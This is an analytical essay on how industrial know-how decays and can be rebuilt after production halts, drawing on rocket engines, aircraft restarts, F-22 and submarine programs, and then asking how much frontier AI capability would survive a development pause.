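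The inspector general hardly mentions lost skill in explaining what went wrong. One of the main problems was the electronic controller, whose parts were no longer sold. The contractor planned to adapt the J-2X's controller, but found that it had to design a new one and underestimated the cost. That work was part of an earlier contract to adapt the 16 old engines, which ran $238 million over its first estimate. Setting up the new production line then added another $102 million and 17 months. The inspector general says the supply chain had weakened over time, and blames NASA and its contractors for underestimating the work. Contract auditors may not notice that a machinist has forgotten something, but they would probably have noticed a serious loss of skill.

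The SLS's solid-fuel boosters had a similar problem. The Shuttle's boosters used insulation containing asbestos, which NASA wanted to replace for health reasons. The new insulation caused manufacturing problems that took two years and hundreds of tests to fix, and the redesign added $365 million to the cost. The company that made the boosters had never stopped working on them, so forgetting didn't cause these problems either.

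L3Harris says that it has managed to "replicate the RS-25's performance and reliability" and that it used modern manufacturing techniques, including on major parts such as the combustion chamber and nozzle. The new engine is therefore an equivalent, not the same product. NASA has ordered 24, and HigherGov's *NNM16AA02C* shows that the contract could now be worth $3.7 billion. *NASA Conducts Latest RS-25 Engine Test in Support of Future Artemis Missions* (Black, 2026) reports that NASA was still test-firing RS-25s in November 2026.

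### Could not or would not

The United States could almost certainly have built an equivalent of the Saturn V at any time since 1973. In 1992 it had spare engines to copy, a set of notes and tapes, and more than 300 people who knew the main engine. It had no comparable archive for the tanks, but aerospace companies never stopped building large tanks. An exact copy would have been much harder to build because of the missing parts and the hand-welding, and nobody had much reason to want one.

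The F-1 lacked a sponsor. A senior study in 1992 recommended bringing back the F-1A, but by then the plan to return to the Moon had no political support. When Congress ordered a heavy rocket in 2010, it required NASA to use existing Shuttle contracts and hardware. The Shuttle engine had a workforce, a contractor with a current contract, and members of Congress who cared about both. The F-1 had been out of production for about forty years and had none of these. A long halt can therefore prevent a technology from being revived even when its know-how survives, because the people who would have lobbied for it have moved on.

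The F-1A also may not have been a bad buy. It has more than four times the thrust of an RS-25, and Rocketdyne's price of $15 million comes to about $21 million in 2005 dollars. NASA hopes to reduce the manufacturing cost of an RS-25 to $70.5 million, excluding overheads. But Rocketdyne's forecasts tended to be low. It once expected to make a disposable version of the Shuttle engine for $40 million, and inflation explains only part of the difference between that and NASA's figure.

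Newer rockets have removed most of the practical need to rebuild the F-1. Space Today notes that Blue Origin makes the BE-4, an engine comparable to the RS-25, for less than $20 million, and that SpaceX wants to reduce the cost of its Raptor to below $1 million. The Raptor powers Starship, which has about twice the Saturn V's thrust at liftoff. The designers of these engines started from newer methods instead of reviving the F-1, and a company that wants a very large rocket today has little use for the twenty volumes.

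The loss mattered more for sending people to the Moon, because after the last Saturn V flew, NASA had no rocket that could do so until the SLS first flew in 2022, almost fifty years later. The SLS has now flown twice, and in July 2026 L3Harris delivered the engines for the third flight (L3Harris, 2026). That flight is due in 2027 and will stay in Earth orbit. A Moon landing is planned for 2028. The current SLS can send 27 metric tons toward the Moon, compared with well over 40 for the Saturn V.

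NASA had planned to close most of that gap with a more powerful upper stage, but in March 2026 it told Boeing to stop work on it. By then the contract for the stage was worth almost $2 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Interim Memorandum, NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026). The auditors projected that finishing the first one would have taken until November 2028 and brought its cost to $3.7 billion. In June 2026 NASA was still deciding whether it could use the leftover hardware for anything else.

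## Statistical studies of forgetting and of restarted production

Fogbank, plutonium pits and the Saturn V are single cases, each affected by its own managers and chance events. Economists and cost analysts have instead used factory records of the labor hours spent on each aircraft or ship. If labor per unit rises after a factory slows or stops production, they can estimate how much knowledge the factory lost and compare these estimates across programs.

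### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a steady percentage each time a factory doubled the total number it had built. His figure was 20 percent. If the first plane took 100,000 hours, the second would take 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. Economists write this learning curve as

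L = A × E^(−b)

where L is the labor for one plane, A is the labor for the first plane, E is the factory's experience, and b sets how fast the factory learns. A 20 percent fall per doubling means that b is 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

In Wright's version, experience is just the number of planes built so far. A plane from twenty years ago counts as much as one from last month, and a factory that closes for a decade loses nothing. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped this assumption in a 1990 study of wartime shipyards. They let experience fade:

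Experience this month = δ × experience last month + output last month

The retention factor, δ, is the share of experience that carries over from one month to the next. If δ is 1, no experience is lost and the formula reduces to Wright's. If δ is 0.96, a factory with 100 units of experience will have 98 next month if it builds two planes this month, and 96 if it builds none.

Forgetting limits how much experience a factory can accumulate. At a steady rate of production, experience stops growing once each month's output only replaces what is forgotten. If the factory keeps 96% of its experience each month (δ = 0.96), that happens when its experience equals 25 months of output. A factory that had built two planes a month for thirty years would have 50 planes' worth of experience, and its labor per plane would have stopped falling long before the thirty years were over.

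Steady production also makes forgetting hard to detect. The same records might fit a factory that learns at 20 percent per doubling of cumulative output and forgets nothing, or one that learns at 25 percent and forgets 5 percent. To distinguish the two, economists need data from a factory whose output rose and fell substantially.

### An airliner with an erratic production record

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. The market was very unstable, and output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained the company's labor records for nearly every plane.

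Over the first 112 planes, labor per plane fell by about 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, much as Wright would have expected. The 112th took 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth of what the first had taken. Labor per plane then rose, which doesn't happen on an ordinary learning curve, and it was at a second peak when Lockheed finished the 181st plane in March 1980.

The formula with forgetting fits both halves of the record. Benkard estimated that the factory's experience carried over from month to month at a rate of δ = 0.96, so about 61 percent survives a year. Labor fell by 35 to 40 percent with each doubling of experience. This is faster than in most older studies, but experience is harder to double when it keeps fading. Adding δ accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation that the ordinary curve had left unexplained.

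Benkard checked several other explanations. Machinists went on strike in the last three months of 1977, but production was already very low, and the strike ended without significant changes to the contract. Labor per plane peaked when output was high again, not when output was lowest, as would be expected if Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll.

Part of the rise is explained by a new model, the shorter L-1011-500, which Lockheed began building on the same line in 1978. Only about 70 percent of the experience with one model seems to have carried over to the other, so the first L-1011-500 took about 25 percent more labor than one more plane of the old model would have. Many restarted programs also change the product. On these figures, a factory that stopped for a year and then resumed with a similar but modified plane would have 43 percent of its useful experience, compared with the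 61 percent it would have if it resumed with the same plane.

Lockheed's labor contract is a likely reason for its forgetting, though the records don't show the cause. When the company laid people off, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could then displace people below them. When it hired, workers moved back up in the same way, and one opening could move as many as ten people. Lockheed therefore had to retrain many of the workers it kept as well as the ones it recruited. Some workers probably also forgot how to do particular tasks, because a single assembly could take four weeks and a worker might not repeat a task for a long time.

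### What the formula implies for a halt

During a halt output is zero, so the formula becomes very simple. Experience shrinks by 4 percent a month, whatever the factory had at the start. Suppose that labor falls by 37.5 percent per doubling, the middle of Benkard's range, which makes b about 0.68. After a one-year halt, 61 percent of experience is left, and labor per plane is 0.61^(−0.68), or about 1.39 times what it was. Longer halts work the same way:

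| Length of halt | Experience left | Labor per plane, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.9 times |
| 3 years | 23% | 2.7 times |
| 5 years | 8.6% | 5.3 times |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 28 times |

The factory would then relearn. If it had reached its ceiling before a five-year halt and restarted at its old rate of output, after one year each plane would still take about 74 percent more labor than before the halt, and after two years about 33 percent more. The loss is therefore temporary, provided that someone pays for the expensive early planes.

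These figures extrapolate well beyond the data, because Lockheed never stopped building the L-1011. Benkard found no sign that forgetting sped up or slowed down as output changed, but his test covered only Lockheed's actual range of output.

The last row of the table also can't be right. The first L-1011 took about six times as much labor as the best one, so by this formula a halt of about five and a half years would have erased everything Lockheed had learned, and a longer halt would have left it worse off than when it began. That is hard to believe of a company that still had the drawings and tools, so forgetting must slow down at some point. A smooth curve also can't describe a loss like Fogbank's, where ignorance of a single impurity contributed to a $69 million overrun.

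### Shipyards, a car plant and strikes

Estimates of δ for other industries are very different. According to Benkard, the two earlier studies to measure forgetting, one of wartime shipyards and one of franchises, put it between 0.75 and 0.85. At those values, only 5 to 15 percent of experience would remain after a year. At 0.75, a shipyard would lose half its experience in less than two and a half months.

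Argote, Beckman and Epple based the shipyard estimate on data from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Peter Thompson disputed it in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007). Using better data on the same program, he found much lower rates of forgetting, perhaps zero.

Estimates can differ this much because economists infer forgetting from changes in productivity that their other variables don't explain. Wartime shipyards changed their workforce, their equipment and sometimes their product within a few years. If labor per ship rose for a reason missing from the data, the estimate of forgetting would include that increase. Thompson's result is a good reason to distrust the highest rates. It doesn't settle whether the estimate for aircraft is too high. Benkard had records for individual planes, and output varied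 more, but his estimate still comes from one factory.

Researchers also disagree about where know-how is held. Benkard thinks an aircraft maker's experience is mostly in its workers, so it leaves when they do. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson came to a different conclusion about a car assembly plant in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013). Defects fell quickly in the weeks after the plant began a new model year. When a second shift started later, its defect rate was already close to the first shift's improved rate. The second shift had not gone through the early weeks of mistakes, so most of the learning was evidently in the plant's equipment and procedures.

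If that is generally true, an owner who closes a plant but leaves it intact should keep much of what was learned there. But the second shift joined a running plant, where managers and engineers were present and somebody had just fixed the faults. Workers who enter a plant that has been closed for ten years have no such help. Car assembly is also easier to learn than airliner assembly, since each worker repeats the same short task hundreds of times a day.

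Strikes show what happens when production stops but the team stays together. Morris Kleiner, Jonathan Leonard and Adam Pilarski studied a commercial aircraft plant in *How Industrial Relations Affects Plant Performance* (2002). Strikes and slowdowns lowered productivity, but it returned to its earlier level within one to four months. Perhaps idleness does little harm if the same people return to the same jobs. But the strikes were short. Even at Benkard's rate (δ = 0.96), a three-month stoppage would raise labor per plane by only about 9 percent, and a plant could make up much of that fairly soon. The study therefore doesn't rule out Benkard's rate, and it has little bearing on a halt long enough for people to find other work.

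### Aircraft programs that did restart

The most direct evidence comes from factories that stopped completely and started again. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler 1993) gathered records on 11 programs, ten for aircraft or helicopters and one for a small missile, for RAND, which does much of its research for the American military. Manufacturers had restarted seven of the programs and drawn up restart proposals for three more. The records on the eleventh only described how to close a line. The breaks in production lasted from about a year to a couple of decades.

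Birkler compared the labor for the first unit after the restart with the labor for the very first unit the manufacturer had ever built:

| Type of labor | First restarted unit, as a share of the original first unit | Range | Fall per doubling, original run | Fall per doubling, after restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 52% | 29–82% | 20% | 12% |
| Quality control | 52% | 35–74% | 24% | 16% |
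| Tooling | 40% | 18–55% | 31% | 26% |
| Engineering | 29% | 6–53% | 39% | 21% |

Birkler's summary gives the engineering figure as 20 percent, but the three cases it is based on average 29 percent. The samples for the other types are also small, with ten cases for production labor and three or four for each of the rest.

Restarting production also took one-time labor, such as designing the product and setting up the line, but only about 10 percent as much as the original program. This figure rests on two aircraft. Lockheed did restart the C-5 cargo plane, with a figure of 11 percent, but the figure for the S-3 submarine hunter comes from proposals. Rocketdyne's estimate for the F-1 engine, 12 to 18 percent of the original development cost, was also a proposal.

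Restarting production reduced labor more than it reduced delivery time. Manufacturers delivered the first aircraft from a restarted line about three years after signing the contract, only a year or two faster than in the original program. Birkler thinks this comparison understates the advantage of restarting, because the armed forces already had pilots, mechanics, manuals and spare parts for a plane in service.

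Restarting at half the first unit's labor is a substantial loss, because the first unit of any aircraft takes far more labor than later ones. On average, production labor restarted at about the level of the 11th aircraft in the original run. Suppose a factory had built 200 planes, and labor per plane had fallen by the usual 20 percent with each doubling of total output. The 200th plane would have taken 18 percent as much labor as the first. If the factory restarted at 52 percent, its next plane would take nearly three times as much labor as the 200th.

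Restarted factories also improved more slowly. Manufacturers told Birkler that late drawings, faulty tools and missing parts had been much more common in the original programs. Restarted lines therefore had less room to improve. Based on average figures for production labor, a restarted line would need less labor per plane than the original run for about the first 115 aircraft, and more after that. Industry analysts told Birkler that the two labor curves flatten out and don't really cross, although they did in a few cases.

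The length of the break did not help to predict how much labor the restarted aircraft needed, though it did matter once Birkler included the one-time costs. At a RAND workshop in 1992, manufacturers agreed that a company's loss of learning occurs in the first year or two and is trivial after that. In Lockheed's experience, some learning survived even a ten-year break, as long as the company kept the same approach to tooling. An Air Force rule of thumb from 1957 had assumed that all learning was lost after four years.

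This conflicts with the formula, in which experience keeps fading at the same rate. The two may describe different situations, since Benkard studied a running factory that lost and reshuffled its people gradually. When a line closes, most of the team leaves at once, and the remaining knowledge, held in drawings, tools and the company's other projects, fades much more slowly. That would produce a steep drop followed by a long plateau, which fits the restarts better than the table of halts does. With so few programs, however, Birkler could easily have missed a moderate effect of time.

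These programs are also a favorable sample, because companies restart a line when they expect to succeed. Nobody has comparable records for lines that had deteriorated too far for anyone to try restarting them. The makers of the C-5 and the S-3 also kept producing spare parts and doing maintenance during the break in production, so some of the skill was still in use.

### How to close a factory so that it can reopen

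Closing a line carelessly is often in the manufacturer's interest. Storage costs money that the company can't charge to any contract, and Birkler reports that some manufacturers wanted to make sure an old product couldn't return to compete with their next one. Birkler therefore recommends that the government pay for a "smart shutdown" and that everyone involved plan as if none of the current workers will be available for the restart.

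Birkler and the manufacturers listed 40 items worth keeping and marked 26 as essential. They include drawings, test procedures, software, parts lists, supplier lists and the inspection records that serve as step-by-step building instructions. The only essential items that are expensive to keep are the assembly tools, the master gauges and any unique machine tools. Companies lose documents when they move or reorganize, so Birkler advises storing copies in more than one place.

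Planning for suppliers needs to start early, because some make their last parts years before the factory delivers its last aircraft. Birkler suggests going through every purchased item, from raw materials to complex equipment, and asking whether anyone is likely to be selling it in ten years. The plan should be ready by the time the final production order is placed.

The advice on tacit knowledge is rather limited. Birkler recommends filming assembly and interviewing key workers, partly for training material, but the list classes videos, lessons learned and the names of key people as optional. The manufacturers evidently thought that new workers with good drawings and the right tools could manage without them. This may be true for metal airframes, which many people know how to build. An Army ammunition plant had more trouble with a 16-inch shell it had last made in the 1950s, because it could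 find nobody who had ever run the line.

The best evidence that such preparation saves money comes from the B-1 bomber. When the government canceled the first version, Rockwell, the manufacturer, spent about $10 million of its own money storing the special tools. It later estimated that this had saved about $1 billion when the government ordered the B-1B. Rockwell had an incentive to overstate the savings, but even a tenth of that estimate would be about ten times what it spent on storage.

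A sponsor can also keep a line running slowly instead of closing it. Birkler's rough calculations suggest that closing is cheaper if the gap will last longer than one or two years. Keeping the M-1 tank line open, for example, would have meant buying at least ten tanks a month at $5 million each. After 20 months that would have cost $1 billion, about as much as bringing closed factories back to full production.

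Most products aren't worth even a modest effort to prepare for a production restart. Only 35 of the 115 weapons that Birkler reviewed looked like reasonable candidates. The others were still in production, had better substitutes, or were unlikely to be wanted again.

### Pricing a restart of the F-22

The Air Force asked RAND to apply this work to the F-22, its most advanced fighter, as production drew to a close. RAND's *Ending F-22A Production* (2010) estimated the cost of 75 more aircraft under three plans. They would cost an average of $173 million each if production continued without a break, and $227 million each if it stopped for two years and then restarted. Slowing to five aircraft a year for three years and then speeding up again would cost $213 million each, only $14 million less than stopping and restarting.

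The two-year break added about $4 billion to the total cost. Only about $430 million of this was for closing and reopening the line. Nearly all the rest was the added expense of building aircraft with people and suppliers who had to relearn the work.

RAND based the relearning assumptions in its F-22 estimate on seven of the earlier restarted programs, so the estimate isn't independent evidence of forgetting. For those programs, RAND calculated what share of the experience from previous output seemed to have been retained when production restarted. For production labor, the share averaged 14 percent and ranged from less than 1 percent to 38 percent. None of the programs was nearly as complex as the F-22, so the estimate could be far too high or far too low.

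RAND also examined how a two-year gap would affect the F-22's roughly 1,000 direct suppliers. The main airframe contractors didn't want RAND to question their suppliers, so the contractors answered on the suppliers' behalf. They expected only about 2 percent of the airframe suppliers to leave the business, but worried about the availability of skilled labor at about three-quarters of them. Across the whole program, about a fifth of suppliers had at least an even chance of a problem that would make them unavailable.

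One supplier near Seattle welded sections of the F-22's fuselage with electron beams in a vacuum chamber. It had made more than 170 tail booms, and 99.9 percent of them had passed inspection. The F-22 program was the plant's only customer. RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011) reports that once the plant closed, the company expected to need four to five years to set up the process again and get it approved. Another part needed an inspection that only one reactor in the country was big enough for. Retraining the reactor's staff would cost $175,000, but recertifying them would take 12 to 18 months.

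The Air Force could store all the tools it needed only for production, mostly in shipping containers, for $17 million plus about $150,000 a year. RAND estimated that 75 aircraft would cost $17.8 billion after a full shutdown, compared with $13.8 billion with no break in production. Storing the tools would therefore cost less than half a percent of the $4 billion difference, but it would not prevent most of that extra cost.

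To reduce the cost of relearning, the contractors were preparing "smartbooks", which recorded work instructions, shortcuts, videos of difficult procedures and what individual workers had figured out. They resemble the twenty volumes that Rocketdyne compiled on the F-1. RAND was unsure how effective the smartbooks would be and assumed in its estimate that they would save nothing. The Air Force hasn't restarted production, so they haven't been tested.

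### When the skilled workers have gone

Birkler qualified these encouraging results by noting that in every case the original manufacturer still existed and could hire enough people who had the skills or could learn them readily. American companies never stopped building aircraft, so a firm that closed one line could find workers on another. Birkler warned that restarts might be much harder if a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed, though starting a new program in those circumstances might be harder still.

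British submarine designers came close to this situation in the 1990s. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness, the only one in Britain still building nuclear submarines, had done most of its design work on the Vanguard class in the 1980s. After the Cold War it had no new submarine to design, and its workforce fell from about 13,000 to about 3,000. It was still finishing the last Vanguards, so it kept more of its building skill than of its design skill. In March 1997 the Ministry of Defence ordered three submarines of a new type, the Astute class.

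The yard had too few experienced designers, and they were using three-dimensional design software that was new to British submarines. By 2003 the program was years late, and the ministry and BAE Systems, which had bought the yard, had to renegotiate the contract. In 2009 the first three boats were 57 months behind schedule and £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over budget. The navy commissioned HMS Astute in August 2010, more than 13 years after ordering it. In 1993 Birkler had suggested that if the makers of specialized parts for ship reactors disbanded their staff, the first new delivery might take ten years or more.

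Bad management contributed to the problems along with lost skill, and as with Fogbank, each made the other worse. The ministry had given the contractor responsibility for the design while cutting its own technical staff, so it was slow to see how much trouble the program was in. It had also agreed on a price before anyone knew what building the boats would involve. The ministry's loss of expertise was arguably a form of forgetting too, since it no longer had enough people who could judge a submarine design.

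The Astute was also a harder project than the restarts in Birkler's sample. Those companies were making a product they had made before, sometimes with improvements, and they had the old drawings and tools, whereas Barrow had to design a better submarine than its last one. The overrun therefore can't be used as a restart cost ratio, but it does suggest that Birkler was right to limit the findings to industries that still have skilled people to hire.

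Barrow recovered with help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines throughout the 1990s and sent experienced designers and managers to the yard from 2003. Their role was much like that of the Russian physicist who brought his sapphire crystals to Glasgow. The yard has since delivered more boats of the class. This help was available because the gap was confined to Britain and a close ally with a working design team was willing to share what it knew. If the Americans had stopped designing submarines at the same time, Barrow would have had to rebuild the skill from its own archives and remaining veterans.

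## How much of frontier AI capability is written down

The Barrow shipyard had drawings of its earlier submarines but still needed experienced designers from abroad. A company that stopped developing frontier AI could also keep exact copies of its models, but making a better model takes much more than the old weights, and some of that is harder to store.

### The parts of the capability

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has divided the research work of a frontier company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. A halt would affect the things that this work depends on in different ways:

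| Part | How easy it is to store | Who has it | How it would age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Very easy | Anyone | Slowly, though new chips may call for different settings |
| Unpublished methods | Easy if the staff wrote them down | Each company, and people who have left it | They disappear if the company closes |
| Training code and logs | Easy | Mostly the companies; a few groups publish theirs | Code stops working as other software and chips change |
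| Data | Easy but bulky | Companies, and public collections of web text | Text goes out of date and licenses expire |
| Weights | Easy | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them | Copies last, but the model learns nothing new |
| Chips and data centers | Only as machinery | Cloud and AI companies | Parts fail, and newer chips make old ones uneconomic |
| Teams | Impossible | Nobody, once they disperse | Members take other jobs and lose practice |

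AI companies used to publish most of what they did, but OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, and OpenAI's main rivals have since become nearly as secretive. Secret methods aren't necessarily tacit, because staff have usually recorded them in code or internal reports. A company that survived a halt could therefore keep its methods, but anyone starting from public sources would have to rediscover them.

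Developers also rarely publish how they select and prepare their training data. The raw text of the web is easy to copy, but deciding which pages to keep, how often to repeat them and what to add takes a great deal of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and none came with the full recipe for its data.

Training code depends on dozens of other programs, and engineers tune it to one generation of chips. After ten years it might run only on old machines. An archive would also need the surrounding software and someone to check periodically that everything still ran.

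Data centers need constant staffing. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, most of them caused by hardware faults. If a pause stopped only the training of more capable models, technicians would stay in practice by running the existing ones. They would lose that practice if the pause also shut down the data centers.

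### How quickly other developers catch up

Most developers can't read the leading companies' internal reports, so the time they take to catch up gives a rough idea of how much the secret and unwritten knowledge is worth. They currently take months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Mozilla estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In early December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind, based on how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

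The lag is longer on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in finding and exploiting security flaws in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had put that gap at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

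Followers also seem to need much less computing. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 66 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about 5.8 trillion trillion and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. If Moonshot had been restarting a halted program, its restart cost ratio for an equivalent product, measured in computing, would have been below 0.1. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, though, and neither training figure includes salaries or the experiments that came before the final run.

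These lags are good evidence that several organizations have the necessary skill, but much weaker evidence that the skill is written down, because Moonshot has experienced staff and unpublished methods of its own.

Followers can also train their own model on a leading model's answers to a large number of questions, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of doing this through thousands of fake accounts. A program restarting after a halt could do the same with its own stored models. Distillation would help it recover an equivalent of the old product quickly, but would do much less for renewed progress, because a model trained on another's answers mostly learns to do what the other could already do.

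### Complete recipes and copies of R1

A few groups publish almost everything about their models. Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, has released the weights, data, training code, logs and copies saved partway through training for its OLMo models since February 2024. The largest OLMo 3 model, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters. In Ai2's tests it came close to the best open-weight models of its size, though it had trained on about a sixth as much text as one of them.

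This is about as complete as an AI archive gets, but it describes a small model. By the usual rule of thumb, a training run takes six operations per parameter per token, or word fragment, of text. OLMo 3 trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.2 trillion trillion operations, less than a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-5. Apertus, the Swiss public model that Mozilla mentions, is a larger complete release from September 2025. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its run took about as much computation as Kimi K2.5's. It still performed far below frontier models, partly because its makers had not trained it to reason at length. No one has published a complete recipe for a frontier model, so no new team has been able to try following one.

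Marin, a project based at Stanford, goes further by publishing its failures as it works. Partway through training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, the model's errors repeatedly jumped. After other repairs failed, the team changed the model's design mid-run, and the model recovered. Collins wanted physicists to publish how many attempts a result had taken. Marin does roughly that, and a later team could use its records to avoid repairs that didn't work.

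The best-known test of written methods began on January 20, 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. DeepSeek had trained it to reason at length by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of the method, but not the training data or code. R1 was itself partly a reproduction. In September 2024, OpenAI had shown that a model trained this way did far better on hard problems, but had not explained how to do it. Like the Soviet bomb designers, DeepSeek knew that the approach worked, and it published something comparable about four months later.

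The first copies of DeepSeek's method appeared within a week of its publication. Jiayi Pan, a graduate student at Berkeley, and some colleagues spent less than $30 training a 3-billion-parameter model to check its own work on an arithmetic puzzle. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used 8,000 mathematics problems to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a hard high-school competition from 17 to 33 percent.

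Matching DeepSeek's results on larger models was harder. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published method to a 32-billion-parameter model and scored 30 on the same competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. The team complained that the leading developers were concealing key details. By March 2025 it had found four changes that raised its score to 50 in half as many training steps, and it published them with its code and data. In July Alibaba released an open-weight reasoning model that scored 146 on Epoch AI's index, above the 142 of DeepSeek's own updated R1. The details missing from DeepSeek's paper delayed a strong team by about two months, a setback closer to the Iranian engineers' trouble with gloves than to the loss of Fogbank.

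One finding about these reproductions does resemble Fogbank. Most of the groups had started from Alibaba's Qwen models. Later in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington found that one Qwen model improved by about 20 points on a mathematics test even when they rewarded its answers at random, compared with nearly 30 points when they rewarded correct ones. The same random rewards did little for models from Meta and Ai2. Part of the recipe's success evidently came from something already in the Qwen models that its users didn't know about. A team that had kept only the papers and started from a different model would have got poor results without knowing why. In AI, at least, the original ingredient is easy to keep, because the starting weights are a file.

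### Where reading was not enough

Published papers, money and chips were not enough to keep Meta at the frontier. It had made some of the best open-weight models, employed many well-known researchers and spent about $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centers and equipment. Its staff could also read DeepSeek's paper. Yet the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 were disappointing, and it put off releasing the largest one.

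Meta then brought in experienced people from outside. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company, and hired Scale's chief executive to run a new laboratory. It also recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and other rivals, and news reports put a few of the pay packages above $200 million. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch's index. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released within five weeks of it, scored 156. Meta had caught up in about ten months, much as laboratories could suddenly build a cyclotron once they hired one of its inventor's students.

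The recruits may have brought knowledge that was secret rather than tacit, though, and Meta was also adding chips quickly. The scale of equipment spending could also explain the pay. When a company spends $72 billion a year on equipment, someone who makes that equipment 1 percent more productive is worth $720 million a year, even if their skill could easily be written down. High pay shows that experienced people save a company time during a race, but not that a company with ten years to spare would fail without them.

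Other comparisons support the same conclusion as Meta's, but less clearly. Amazon owns far more data centers than Moonshot, yet Raschka puts Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may not have put its best work into a model it gives away. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 500 trillion trillion operations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5, but it scored slightly lower. Both computing estimates are speculative and the difference in scores is within the margin of error, but such a large gap in computing suggests OpenAI knew more about using its chips well.

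People who have managed large training runs also describe relying heavily on judgment. In 2022, Meta published the logbook for its model OPT-175B. Over two months, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. When the model's errors began to grow, they went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. The logbook records what they did, but whoever was on duty had to judge how soon to step in and how far back to go.

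While Google's engineers were training PaLM in 2022, the model's errors jumped on about 20 occasions. They found that they could fix this by going back about 100 steps and skipping a few hundred batches of data. The skipped data wasn't bad in itself, since it caused no trouble when they tried it from a different starting point. The remedy was written down, but like the baffles in the F-1 engine, it had little theory behind it.

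Yi Tay, who left Google to help found the start-up Reka, wrote in 2024 about training models without Google's resources. Reka's team couldn't afford many trial runs, so it chose most settings by instinct acquired over years at larger companies, and it needed only a few trials to get a strong model. The clusters of chips it rented varied so much in quality that getting a good one was partly luck. Tay, like the bomb designers, had an interest in experience being seen as valuable. His account also suggests that a team without experience would run more trials instead. Skill and computing partly substitute for each other, so a restarted program with plenty of chips could make up for some of what its people didn't know.

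### AI models as stand-ins for a dispersed team

Rocketdyne's tapes recorded answers only to the questions its interviewers thought to ask. A stored AI model can answer new questions, write code and run experiments, and no earlier program could store such an assistant. Because a model learns from examples rather than stated rules, it may also have picked up some skills that nobody put into words, if people with those skills left enough written work.

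The leading companies already hand over much of their work to AI. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. It based that estimate on its own models' ratings, at a time when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had said in June that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. The June figure is hard to compare with the August estimate because it counts choices made within a piece of work rather than who leads it.

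OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague instruction. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks, but its 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention it.

All of this happened in companies full of experts, who chose the projects and could tell when something had gone wrong. The figures therefore show how much skilled people can delegate, not what the models could do after those people had left. They do suggest that a restart would need fewer people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training program with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, randomly assigned. Those with Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as the others did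 in eight.

AI agents, models that can use a computer and work through a long task by themselves, are now very good at engineering. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI models, of the longest tasks that models complete about half the time. In 2022 these were tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and by early 2026 they were tasks that take about 12 hours. On one benchmark that tests whether agents can rerun published studies from their code and data, scores rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025, according to *AI R&D Automation*. A new team that inherited a well-kept archive could probably have its agents do much of the work of getting the old code running.

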